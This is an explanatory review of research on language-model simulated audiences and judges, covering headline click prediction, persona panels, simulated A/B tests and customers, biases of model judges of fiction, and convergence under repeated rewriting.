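Qwen may also have seen the archive, or the winning headlines that Upworthy published, during its original training. When given the first half of each of 600 headlines, it completed only one of them exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. Jung and An didn't run this check on the Claude models, but recall would have helped those models pick winners, so it can't explain why they did worse.

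Both researchers work for the company Sigmine. They fixed the main comparison before running it and reported that their own preferred training method, at 87.4%, did not beat the existing one by a significant margin. They added the comparison with the 0.6B model after seeing other results, but it held up when they retrained the model with different random seeds.

### The question-mark error

Jung and An also checked which features each predictor favoured. In the test pairs, headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks (a correlation of −0.174). Qwen, when asked, tended to pick headlines with question marks (+0.075). Opus tended to pick headlines without them, but the correlation was weaker than in the real clicks (−0.072).

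These correlations are easier to interpret as percentages. If a share p of the pairs contains exactly one question headline, and that headline wins with probability w, the correlation is approximately

√p · (2w − 1)

About a quarter of the pairs contained at least one question headline. If few contained two, real readers preferred the question in about 33% of those pairs. The prompted Qwen picked it in about 57%, Opus in about 43%, and the trained Qwen in about 32%.

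Questions are therefore a likely simulator quirk of the asked Qwen. Suppose a loop starts with a pool of headlines, 20% of which are questions. In each round, it pairs headlines at random, keeps the one the simulated audience prefers, and adds a reworded copy of each survivor in the same form. If q is the share of questions before a round, the share afterwards is

q² + 2q(1 − q)w

After ten rounds, about half of the headlines are questions when Qwen is asked to judge them, compared with fewer than 1% when real readers are the judges.

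This is an inference, because Jung and An didn't optimize any headlines. It assumes that the preference stays the same as the pool changes and that the headlines are otherwise equally good. The correlation also doesn't prove that the question mark itself put readers off, since question headlines may differ in other ways. But the example shows how a preference that barely affects a single comparison can dominate the output of a loop. Opus's error would be less harmful, because with Opus as the judge, questions would fall to about 5%. The loop would still improve the headlines in this respect, but more slowly.

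Averaging the answers of several models might not fix the error. Jung and An gave both versions of the prompt to Sonnet, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the chat version of Qwen, using the 2,292 pairs outside the 600-pair subset. The actual correlation was −0.185, but the correlations for the models' answers were between −0.061 and +0.061. Readers' choices went against questions more strongly than any of these models' answers did, so averaging in any of them would leave part of the error.

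Training on clicks removed this error (the trained Qwen's correlation was −0.176), but not every discrepancy. Longer headlines tended to win among readers, with a correlation of 0.118, but the trained model favored them more consistently, with a correlation of 0.160. A loop using this model could keep lengthening headlines after the extra length had stopped attracting clicks, though nobody has tested this either.

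### Where records of behaviour help less

For other kinds of behaviour, training on records gave smaller gains or none. The table compares Sonnet with Qwen3-8B after training on the behaviour in question.

| What the model had to predict | Guessing | Sonnet 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two short videos a user watched for longer | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| The same, given what the user had watched before | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
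| Which of up to five news stories a reader clicked | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, given the reader's earlier clicks | about 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Whether a new video had many or few likes per view, from its title | 50% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| The same, with a description of four frames | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |

The watch-time data came from the Chinese app Kuaishou, which had inserted some videos into users' feeds at random. The model saw only the captions, which may contain little information about whether somebody keeps watching. Adding the user's history helped Sonnet but not the trained Qwen, probably because the training didn't teach it to use the history.

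For news, the reader's history mattered much more than training. Including it raised both models' scores by about nine points on the same 1,000 cases. On 3,000 new cases, shown in the table, the two models scored about the same. To predict what one known person will click, a good description of that person's past behaviour may be enough. This result doesn't help a publisher choose one headline for everybody, and giving Sonnet one reader's history didn't improve its predictions of which story was most popular overall.

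The lead on likes is more convincing when the model also has the frame descriptions. With titles alone, the difference was significant for only one of the two ways the researchers accessed Sonnet. On an earlier set of videos, a model given only each video's length scored 68.6%, compared with 71.8% for the trained Qwen with titles, so some of Qwen's accuracy may come from cues like length rather than from modeling viewers' taste.

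*Beyond Action Imitation* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tencent and the National University of Singapore, warns of the same danger in advertising, where a simulator trained only to predict clicks can learn shortcuts. The researchers instead train the simulator to write out a user's reasoning as well as the action, based on records of what the user did with advertisements and other content. The records contain no reasoning, so a stronger model invents it. When that model predicts the wrong action, the researchers reveal the right one and have it write a new explanation. The explanations may make the simulator more accurate, but they are not evidence of why people clicked.

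### Personas and one generic reader

Most simulated audiences still consist of prompted personas, so it matters whether personas improve on simply asking the model. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested this on 190 Upworthy experiments, each with one headline that clearly beat all its rivals. Ten personas, loosely based on American social media users of the time, each rated three times how likely they were to click each headline. A prompt for a generic reader, with no demographic details, also produced 30 ratings per headline.

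With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panel's top-rated headline was the actual winner in 39.1% of experiments, while the generic reader's top-rated headline won in 54.8%. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. The generic reader still picked the winner more often when Maiorano excluded the period of faulty random assignment. Separately, he tried five other ways of combining the personas' ratings, such as taking the median, and none matched the generic reader.

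Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to marketing copy, so a result against persona panels doesn't obviously serve him. The study doesn't establish why the panel did worse. Averaging can't remove errors that all the personas share, but shared errors alone would only make the panel as bad as the generic reader. Playing a role must have added other errors, perhaps by making the model exaggerate the tastes of people of a certain age or job. The panel did better on Reddit post titles, where its favourite won 40.3% of the time against 30.2%, although differences in how the data was collected make that comparison less reliable.

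*Social Agents* (Bhattacharyya, Borah and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Adobe and two universities, reached a more favourable conclusion. Panels of personas beat a single prompted "expert" on eleven tasks, including predicting ad clicks, engagement with tweets and how much people like a webpage. The panels' predictions had correlations of up to 0.71 with human judgments. The largest gain was for webpages, where personas raised GPT-4o's correlation with people's ratings by 164%. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the expert's must have been below 0.38 on this task, so it was a weak baseline.

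In most of the Social Agents tasks, both the personas and the expert were first given five similar items with their real results, while Maiorano's models were given none. Such examples can help considerably. With them, Sonnet improved from 62.8% to 71.2% on headlines. But examples alone can't explain why the personas beat an expert who had the same ones. Perhaps personas add useful variety when the model can infer a typical response from real results, and mostly add stereotypes when it has no results to use. A direct test would run both kinds of prompt, with and without examples, on the same headlines.

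### Forty-seven old web tests

*SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a study from Adobe and ETH Zurich, comes closest to the way companies use simulated audiences. It shows GPT-5 agents with generated personas screenshots of two page designs and asks which would better achieve a goal, such as more sign-ups. The researchers ran the system on 47 past A/B tests with statistically significant winners, drawn from Adobe products, commerce sites and Wikimedia fundraising. SimAB reached a decision in 45 of them and agreed with the real result in 30 of those 45 (67%).

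Always choosing the new design is a better baseline for SimAB than a coin toss, because the new design won 28 of the 45 tests. That rule would have been right 62% of the time. SimAB was right in 30 tests, two more than the rule, but in only eight of the 17 that the old design won. With so few tests, SimAB's true accuracy on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from the low fifties to about 80%.

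The system may be more accurate when it is confident. The abstract reports 83% accuracy for high-confidence cases, but the main text reports 75% for tests the system decided with at most 70 agents and over 80% for those decided with at most 20. Diverse personas also seemed to help. In a separate comparison, replacing them with one fixed persona reduced accuracy from 73% to 63%, the opposite of what Maiorano found.

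An irrelevant detail, such as the order in which images appear, can decide a simulated vote. When the researchers showed agents two identical images, always in the same order and with neutral labels, 887 voted for the second and 52 for the first. Alternating the order removed the bias. A user who always shows a new design second could mistake this bias for a preference for the design.

### Effect sizes, and customers who keep listening

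A simulated audience can also pick the right winner but misjudge how much better it is. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in the Upworthy data. At that rate, a rewrite that actually gained one percentage point in clicks would seem to gain about 0.4 points. Jung and An cite a study with the opposite error, in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting headlines.

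Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, closed the gap by calibration. They use a sample with both human and simulated responses to estimate

μ(x, s) = the average human response among people with characteristics x, when the simulated response is s

They then replace each simulated response with the value of μ and compare the averages for the two versions. This recovers the human effect only if two assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* requires the simulated response to capture everything about the versions that affects people. *Comparability* requires the relation between simulated and human responses to be the same in the new test as in the sample.

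The question-mark error shows how surrogacy can fail. If a question and a statement get the same score from the asked Qwen, readers will probably prefer the statement, but a calibration based only on the score can't distinguish them. Comparability is a particular problem for a revision loop. Calibration can correct for ordinary luck in a high score, because winners in the sample were lucky too, but not for a feature that was rare in the sample and that the loop has made common. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation is most promising, and that new kinds of intervention still need testing on people.

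In simulated sales conversations, the error can depend on what the seller does. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their children. The parent paid in 793 of them. A language model read a sample of these conversations up to several different points and wrote the parent's next message at each one. Another model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding).

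Among parents who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. A typical real parent replied "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. For eventual non-buyers, simulated messages were 0.40 steps closer to buying than real ones, but for eventual buyers they were only 0.09 steps closer. Chen treats this difference as the main evidence that simulators can't imitate people who are losing interest.

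That measure is too strict, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations, but one has privately decided against the service. A simulator that is given only the conversation has to produce the same mixture of replies for both, which will be too keen for one and too reluctant for the other. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, the errors became +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, and the average error almost disappeared. An accurate simulator could produce much the same pattern, although Chen regards it as moving the error from one group to the other.

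Another result avoids this problem because it doesn't separate buyers from non-buyers. After a sales pitch, 45% of the real parents' messages showed that they were considering the purchase, compared with 75% of the simulated parents' messages. After a neutral question, the difference was about one percentage point. Chen infers that an agent trained against these simulated parents would learn that pitching works much better than it does, but didn't train an agent to confirm this. The study also covers only one service, and language models classified all the messages.

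### Eight audiences for the same songs

Clicks and purchases are decisions by individuals, but a hit also depends on people noticing what others like. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured this effect. Its website, Music Lab, let about 14,000 visitors listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experiment randomly assigned the rest each to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

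All eight worlds began with the same songs, zero downloads and similar people, so they were like eight runs of history. The researchers defined a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between two worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

where mᵢⱼ is song i's share of all downloads in world j. Social influence made success both more unequal and less predictable. In a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity and so made the influence stronger, both effects grew. The songs that did best among the independent visitors rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others. Watts (2007), in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, gives the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro. It ranked 26th among the independent visitors, first in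 one world and 40th in another.

This limits what any simulation of spread can predict, however accurately its agents imitate people. According to Watts, a song in the independent visitors' top five had only a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a world with social influence. A simulator that always predicted the same hit would be overconfident. It could instead predict the chances of different outcomes, such as a high chance that one song avoids failure and a small chance that another becomes the biggest hit. To estimate these chances, it has to run the same cascade many times and vary who hears each song first.

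An optimizer that selects for spread and simulates each version only once will tend to favor versions that spread by luck. Averaging many runs would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't correct a mistake in how the agents influence one another. Baumann and Starnini's agents, for instance, responded to the number of contacts who had shared a post as well as the proportion. If people respond only to the proportion, simulated posts will spread on different networks than real posts would.

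None of the validation studies discussed here compares a simulated cascade with a human one. To match the human experiment, a version of Music Lab with language-model agents would have to reproduce the differences between the eight worlds as well as the average popularity of each song. Agents whose tastes vary too little might produce the same hit in every world, or they might copy early choices so closely that success became even more arbitrary than it is among people.

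### Versions written to please the predictor

People wrote Upworthy's headlines and designed the pages in SimAB's tests for real audiences, and the model that later judged this work had not been used to select any of it. High accuracy on such material therefore doesn't rule out overoptimization. The rare grill marks in the burger example would hardly affect a simulator's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but they usually decided the winner of a long search.

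Jung and An came closest to testing unfamiliar material when they removed certain kinds of headline from the training data. A model trained without any pairs containing a question headline did about as well on such pairs as a model trained with them. Leaving out headlines with numbers lowered performance by about two points. This suggests that what the models learned carries over to headline styles missing from their training data. But the unfamiliar headlines were still ordinary ones, and an optimization loop would search specifically for headlines on which the model is wrong. Jung and An note that a model trained on behaviour could serve as the reward for generating new content, but say this use is untested.

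Rieder and colleagues go further and call SimAB suitable for iterative "hill-climbing", in which designers repeatedly improve on the previous winner. Their evidence is that in more than 50 comparisons, the system never ranked design A above B, B above C and C above A. Hill-climbing needs this consistency, but it doesn't show that the system's preferences match people's. A judge who always chose the page with the biggest button would also be consistent, and hill-climbing with that judge would keep enlarging the button whether or not people preferred it.

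The best evidence on content optimized against a simulator is still the human test of El and Zou's sales pitches. People and simulated customers preferred the new pitches by almost the same margin, but the pitches had been only lightly optimized. A stronger test could use Jung and An's trained model. Researchers would generate headlines for new articles, select the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 by predicted clicks, and show all four to randomly chosen readers. If real clicks rose with each step, the model would be accurate enough for that amount of selection. If real clicks peaked at 10 or 100 while predicted clicks kept rising, the peak would show when to stop. The test should also record whether people finished the articles, because readers may click a headline as often as predicted and still be disappointed by the article.

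## What language-model judges reward in stories and other works

Researchers can check a simulated audience's choice of headline against click data. Most short stories have no comparable data, so developers often ask a language model to rate a story and use its rating in place of readers' opinions. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested what kind of prose language models rate highly.

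### High ratings for near-nonsense

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes Heilig's method. He started with a plain scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then added words from categories such as bodily references, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and they consistently rated the nonsense higher. One of the most extreme sentences they rated highly was "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." The models still preferred the nonsense when he turned on their reasoning features, which have them work through a question before answering.

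AFP gives no scores or sample sizes, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed, so the size of the effect is unclear. Many people would also give the plain scene's three flat sentences a low mark for literary quality, so a higher score for another version is only weak evidence of a fault in the judge. A high rating for a meaningless sentence is stronger evidence. If each added piece of jargon raises the score a little, a revision loop could produce such a sentence through small edits.

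The nonsense did not always help. When Heilig inserted it into an argument, the models' assessment could go up or down.

He had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed that GPT's output described some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The phrases may also have been in the newer models' training data. Anyone repeating the test needs new phrases, because a model that recognizes the old ones may rate them differently from other nonsense.

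### Did machine judges shape GPT-5's prose?

Heilig tested how these models judge prose. He also conjectures that machine judges shaped how GPT-5 writes, and he told AFP that such effects could pass from one model to the next, because companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work during development. If a judge in training rewards empty ornament, the model will learn to produce it. But a model could also learn the style from people who spend a minute comparing two samples and reward the more impressive-sounding one, or from its original training text.

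The most direct evidence would be OpenAI's records of who or what rated fiction while GPT-5 was in training. Outside researchers could test the mechanism by training one copy of an open model on people's choices between pairs of stories, and another copy on a model judge's choices between the same pairs. New readers would then try to explain, in their own words, what sentences from each copy mean. If the conjecture is right, the copy trained on the model judge's choices should write more sentences that nobody can explain, and the number should grow with further training. If both copies get equally worse, something other than the model judge is the cause.

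### Do people have the same blind spot?

Henry Shevlin of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the research, told AFP that the effect could "short circuit" a model's judgment. But he wasn't sure people are so different, since almost all forms of reasoning have biases and blind spots. He was more worried about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

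A disputed literary prize may offer an example involving human judges. "The Serpent in the Grove" was a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, ahead of 7,806 other entries. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), an essay by the person who publicly accused the story of being AI-written, criticizes similes that stop making sense on reflection, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." It also mentions a fondness for describing things as humming, which appears in a GPT story that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted in 2025. Heilig's extreme sentence includes a hum too. The detection program Pangram classified the prize story as entirely AI-written. The foundation behind the prize replied that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI.

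Detection programs can be wrong, and the story's authorship remains disputed. Who wrote it may not matter much to Shevlin's argument, because an experienced panel chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty gave a prize to prose that the essayist found hollow. But the judges may simply have enjoyed similes that the essayist disliked, and those similes, though strange, are much less so than Heilig's cryptographic eschaton.

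Readers seem to notice nonsense when it is openly playful. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poetry, readers rated nonsense poems as less serious than modern poems, whether a person or an AI had written them. Heilig's phrases, by contrast, use solemn words about doom and prayer. Researchers would have to show the same phrases to readers and models and compare the ratings to find out whether the phrases exploit a quirk of the simulator or a weakness that people share.

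### People and a model rate the same 200 stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) made this kind of comparison with ordinary stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They combined 100 human-written stories from the WritingPrompts dataset with 100 written by five language models. People and a model judge rated all the stories on 11 qualities without being told who had written them. The table shows average ratings out of 5 for six of the qualities.

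| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the AI stories slightly higher on 10 of the 11 qualities, but the difference was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration. The model judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11.

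Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias towards AI writing. That description fits some qualities better than others. On novelty, the judge's gap was 0.70 points and people's was 0.15. On surprise, the judge favoured the AI stories and people leaned the other way. But on creativity both gaps were about a tenth of a point, and on elaboration people's gap was larger than the judge's. The judge's small gaps were statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. Those gaps might have been larger if the scale had gone above 5.

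The lack of variation in the scores is a more serious problem for a revision loop than the bias. A loop usually compares machine-written versions with one another, so a general preference for machine writing benefits all of them equally. This judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality, fluency, value, effectiveness and elaboration, even though five different models had written them. Choosing the best of 100 such stories by any of these scores would be choosing at random. Comparing stories in pairs, or using the probabilities the model assigns to each rating, as in the burger experiment, might reveal differences that don't appear in the ratings.

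The bias matters more when human and machine work compete for the same places, for instance if a magazine screens submissions with a model or a developer uses one to filter training data. If human and machine stories are equally good but the judge scores one kind slightly higher, a strict cut-off will remove a larger share of the other, and repeated selection can increase even a small advantage.

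On the human stories alone, the judge's ratings did vary, but they matched people's poorly. Tutone and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Without ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the people agreed on which of two stories was more creative about 62% of the time. But there must have been many ties, because the judge's creativity ratings for the 100 human stories averaged 4.90. If it gave whole-number scores, at least 90 of those stories got full marks.

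The judge's creativity ratings also seem to have measured something different from people's. People's ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and had no correlation with surprise. Repeatedly revising stories to raise this judge's creativity ratings might mostly add detail.

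### A preference for its own work?

Whether a judge favours its own writing or machine writing in general matters when models compete, because only the first preference gives an advantage to whichever generator the judge resembles. *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both rated their own stories higher than the human ones. The study used 997 human stories of four to six sentences, each required to include three given words, and 1,071 stories from each model, written under nearly the same instructions. Each model rated the human stories and its own but not the other model's, so the results can't show whether it preferred its own style, preferred machine writing in general, or was responding to a real difference in quality.

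Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had language models judge selections of story ideas instead of written stories. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence ideas for events, characters, settings and styles, and had each model choose the 20 it found most useful for a single story. Each model made 30 selections, and all ten then rated all 300 from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no judge could recognize its own phrasing, although the models differed in which sentences they tended to choose.

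Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on average, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But most of the judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so its high opinion of them was largely justified. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower than the rest. Chae and colleagues separated these influences with the model

score = β₀ + β · own + judge + selector + selection

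where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection itself and 0 otherwise, and the last three terms allow for strict judges, good selectors and repeated ratings of one selection. Across all ten models, β was 0.18 points. When the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, it fell to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This doesn't rule out self-preference in judging finished stories, because any bias that comes from familiar wording should disappear in a test where all the models use the same sentences. But the study shows how easily a preference for better work can be mistaken for self-preference. Chae and colleagues also cite a finding that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges being uncertain which answer is better.

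### What the judge is told about the author

In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), models had no preference for AI writing when they didn't know who had written it. The human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin chose 30, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. 556 people and 13 models saw pairs of passages and chose the one that matched the style better. Some saw the passages without authors' names, some with the correct names, and some with the names swapped.

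| What the evaluators saw | People who chose the AI passage | Models that chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| No authors | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| The true authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| The authors swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The tasks were different, which may explain why the blind result seems to contradict Tutone and colleagues'. Directly comparing how well texts match a style is a narrower task than judging how creative a story is, and Queneau is a stronger writer than most contributors to an online story collection. A model may also recognize a famous text without being told who wrote it. A preference for machine writing can therefore depend on the question asked and on the human work used for comparison.

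When authors' names were attached, both people and models favoured texts attributed to a person. Swapping the labels shifted preferences by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. The effect persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI was described as "award-winning". In a larger test with 14 models as both writers and judges, the shift was 25.8 points.

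*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) also found, across 3,600 model responses, that models rated identical stories lower when a label said an AI had written them. A simulated audience that sees such a label may exaggerate how much real readers will mind, since Haverals and Martin's models reacted about 2.5 times as strongly as people did. But a test without the label may overestimate how well people will receive a song or advertisement that they know an AI made. Haverals and Martin cite an earlier experiment in which listeners found the same piece of music less moving when they believed a machine had composed it.

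Labels can also produce the self-preference that Chae and colleagues didn't find in their blind test. Their judges gave a selection about 4.9 on average when told it was "your own selection", and about 4.5 when told it came from "another language model". The true source made almost no difference. All ten models rated work labelled as their own higher. A program that asks a model to revise "your draft" and then compare it with a rival's may therefore bias the result through that wording alone.

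### Where the preferences might come from

One possible cause is *familiarity*. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and it may rate text higher when that text is easier for it to predict. Tutone and colleagues measured how predictable each story was to the judge itself and found that more predictable stories tended to get higher ratings on all 11 qualities. The correlation was moderate even for novelty and originality, so the judge tended to rate stories as more novel when their wording was more predictable to it. Predictability may not have caused the higher ratings, since predictable stories may differ from others in many other ways.

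A crossed experiment could directly test whether familiarity raises a judge's ratings. Researchers would write two versions of the same story, one more predictable to judge A and the other to judge B. If familiarity drives the ratings, each judge should rate the version it predicts better more highly. If both judges rate the same version higher, they probably share a taste or agree about its quality.

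Another possible cause is the human choices that developers use to train chatbots. If people tend to prefer typical wording, a tendency called *typicality bias*, a model trained on their choices learns to prefer it too. Tutone and colleagues' human raters showed a slight bias of this kind, giving somewhat lower ratings to stories that were harder to predict. The correlation was −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration, and it was weaker for nearly every other quality they rated.

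Even a slight tendency can reduce variety. Suppose the reward a model learns from people's choices is

r(x) = q(x) + α log p(x)

where q is the quality of work x, p is its probability under the original model, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. If developers then train a generator on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the best it can do is

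p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q(x)/β)

Training with α = β changes the earlier mix of 50% hopeful, 30% bittersweet and 20% bleak endings to about 66%, 24% and 11%. This happens even if all three kinds are equally good, because the more typical endings receive a bonus.

Researchers could test whether preference data cause this by having the same model judge the same stories before and after training on human choices. A stronger preference for typical versions after training would suggest that the human choices contributed to it. If the preference was already as strong before training, the model's familiarity with ordinary text would be the better explanation.

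Neither cause explains Heilig's results well, because his extreme phrases are hardly typical English. They may be typical of the text a model predicts after the word "literary". Heilig asked for ratings of literary quality, so the wording of the question is a third possible cause. *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction* (2025) told six models to "Act as a literary critic" and listed "emotional and aesthetic resonance" among its four criteria. Such instructions may lead a model to reward metaphor and solemn vocabulary whether or not they mean anything.

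The simplest test would use a plain sentence, an ornate one that makes sense and an ornate one that doesn't. Some judges would rate literary quality, and others would say whether they wanted to read on or explain what had happened. If the nonsense ranks high only for literary quality, the problem is mostly the question. If the ornate sentence that makes sense always ranks above the nonsense, the models can detect meaning but also favor ornament. *CLIN* (2026) has material for a similar test with human ratings. Five people rated 200 short Persian texts, half of them by GPT-3.5, on six qualities including emotion and attractiveness. The paper also varies the instructions given to model judges of the same texts.

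### Evidence that judges respond to more than ornament

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) took five passages by well-known authors, weakened one feature at a time, and had the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 rate the results out of 10. Ratings fell by an average of 2.8 points when the structure was simplified, 2.3 when the voice was made generic, and only 0.41 when the vocabulary was simplified, which suggests that the model was not simply rewarding elaborate words. Weakening everything together lowered ratings by 5.6 points. The effects varied widely between authors. For example, a generic voice lowered Virginia Woolf's rating by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by 0.4.

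Difficult language wasn't enough for a high score either. A separate test used 30 texts, ranging from writing by Toni Morrison to anonymous forum posts. The news reports had the most complex language by a standard readability formula, but DeepSeek R1 rated them below the literary passages.

Moëll's and Heilig's results may be compatible. A Woolf passage keeps its rhythm and point of view when its fine words are removed, but fine words may be the only thing that makes three flat sentences look literary. The two researchers also tested models from different companies, and Moëll's experiment used only five passages. The passages' fame may also have helped them. DeepSeek R1 named the author or work for four of the five literary passages in its written reasoning about the 30 texts, and it may still have recognized a passage after the vocabulary changed.

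Moëll also found that the model's written reasoning included praise for vocabulary, but the score barely fell when the vocabulary became simpler. A writer who revises based on a simulated reader's comments may therefore work on features that had little effect on the rating.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, provide more favourable evidence for model judges. They had a model assess 50 canonical short stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 written by language models, using detailed criteria and reconsidering its assessment over five rounds. The canonical stories scored highest and the AI stories lowest on cultural, emotional and philosophical qualities alike. The differences were smallest for emotion, which Wang and Zhou take as a sign that models learn emotional patterns more easily than a critical or philosophical stance.

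This judge had no general preference for machine writing. But its scores hardly changed when it assessed a work from its title and reputation instead of the text, so it may have been repeating what critics had already said about the canonical stories. A revision loop compares new versions, which have no reputation. Telling Kafka from pulp fiction is also much easier than choosing between two drafts of the same story. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' experiment would probably have given both drafts full marks.

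Models also differ in how they score. In Chae and colleagues' blind test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections 3.50 out of 7 on average, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02. A strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which work is best, so this difference alone wouldn't harm a revision loop. Some judges' narrow range of scores is a bigger problem. For every quality, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick put at least 81% of their ratings on just two adjacent scores. Judges like these have little influence on the ranking in a panel that averages raw ratings. The panel's ranking may therefore mostly reflect the ratings of the one or two models whose scores vary most.

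## Experiments on whether repeated generation makes works alike

When the winners of a revision loop resemble one another, the simulated audience's preferences may be the cause. But the tendencies of the model that rewrites the works could also make them alike, even if no audience chose between them. Most experiments on convergence test repeated rewriting with no selection step.

They also differ in how they measure similarity. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones, so a shared "lighthouse" counts for more than a shared "the". An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text or picture, with similar lists for similar content. With either method, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of the two lists u and v:

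similarity = u·v / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they have little in common. It doesn't directly measure whether a reader would find two stories alike.

### Fifty rounds of the telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text and an instruction to rephrase it, continue it, or write something new inspired by it. They then passed the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 rounds each, using six models, three instructions and 20 human-written starting texts, with five repetitions of each combination. No audience chose between versions, because each round produced only one.

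One starting text was an angry message telling the reader he was no friend. After GPT-3.5 had continued it 50 times, it had become a tribute to a dead friend. The "inspired by" chain ended in praise of authentic relationships. The rephrased version still politely broke off the friendship.

Instead of comparing texts with one another, the researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each of these they fitted a line

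final value = I + s · starting value

and used it to estimate an *attractor*, a value towards which the texts move. Its position is I/(1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, with I = 0.4 and s = 0.2. A hostile text that starts at −0.8 reaches 0.24 after 50 rounds and about 0.45 after another 50, close to the attractor at 0.5.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. A request to make an advertisement more appealing is probably closer to the open-ended instructions, so a revision loop may drift more than a proofreading tool would. First-round results didn't always predict later ones. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but by the ninth round Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

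Texts can end up different even when an attractor is strong. Its strength measures only how little the starting value predicts the final one, so it would also be close to 1 if the final values were random. With two of the Llama models, the texts split into two groups by positivity. Texts can also be equally cheerful, long and easy to read but tell different stories.

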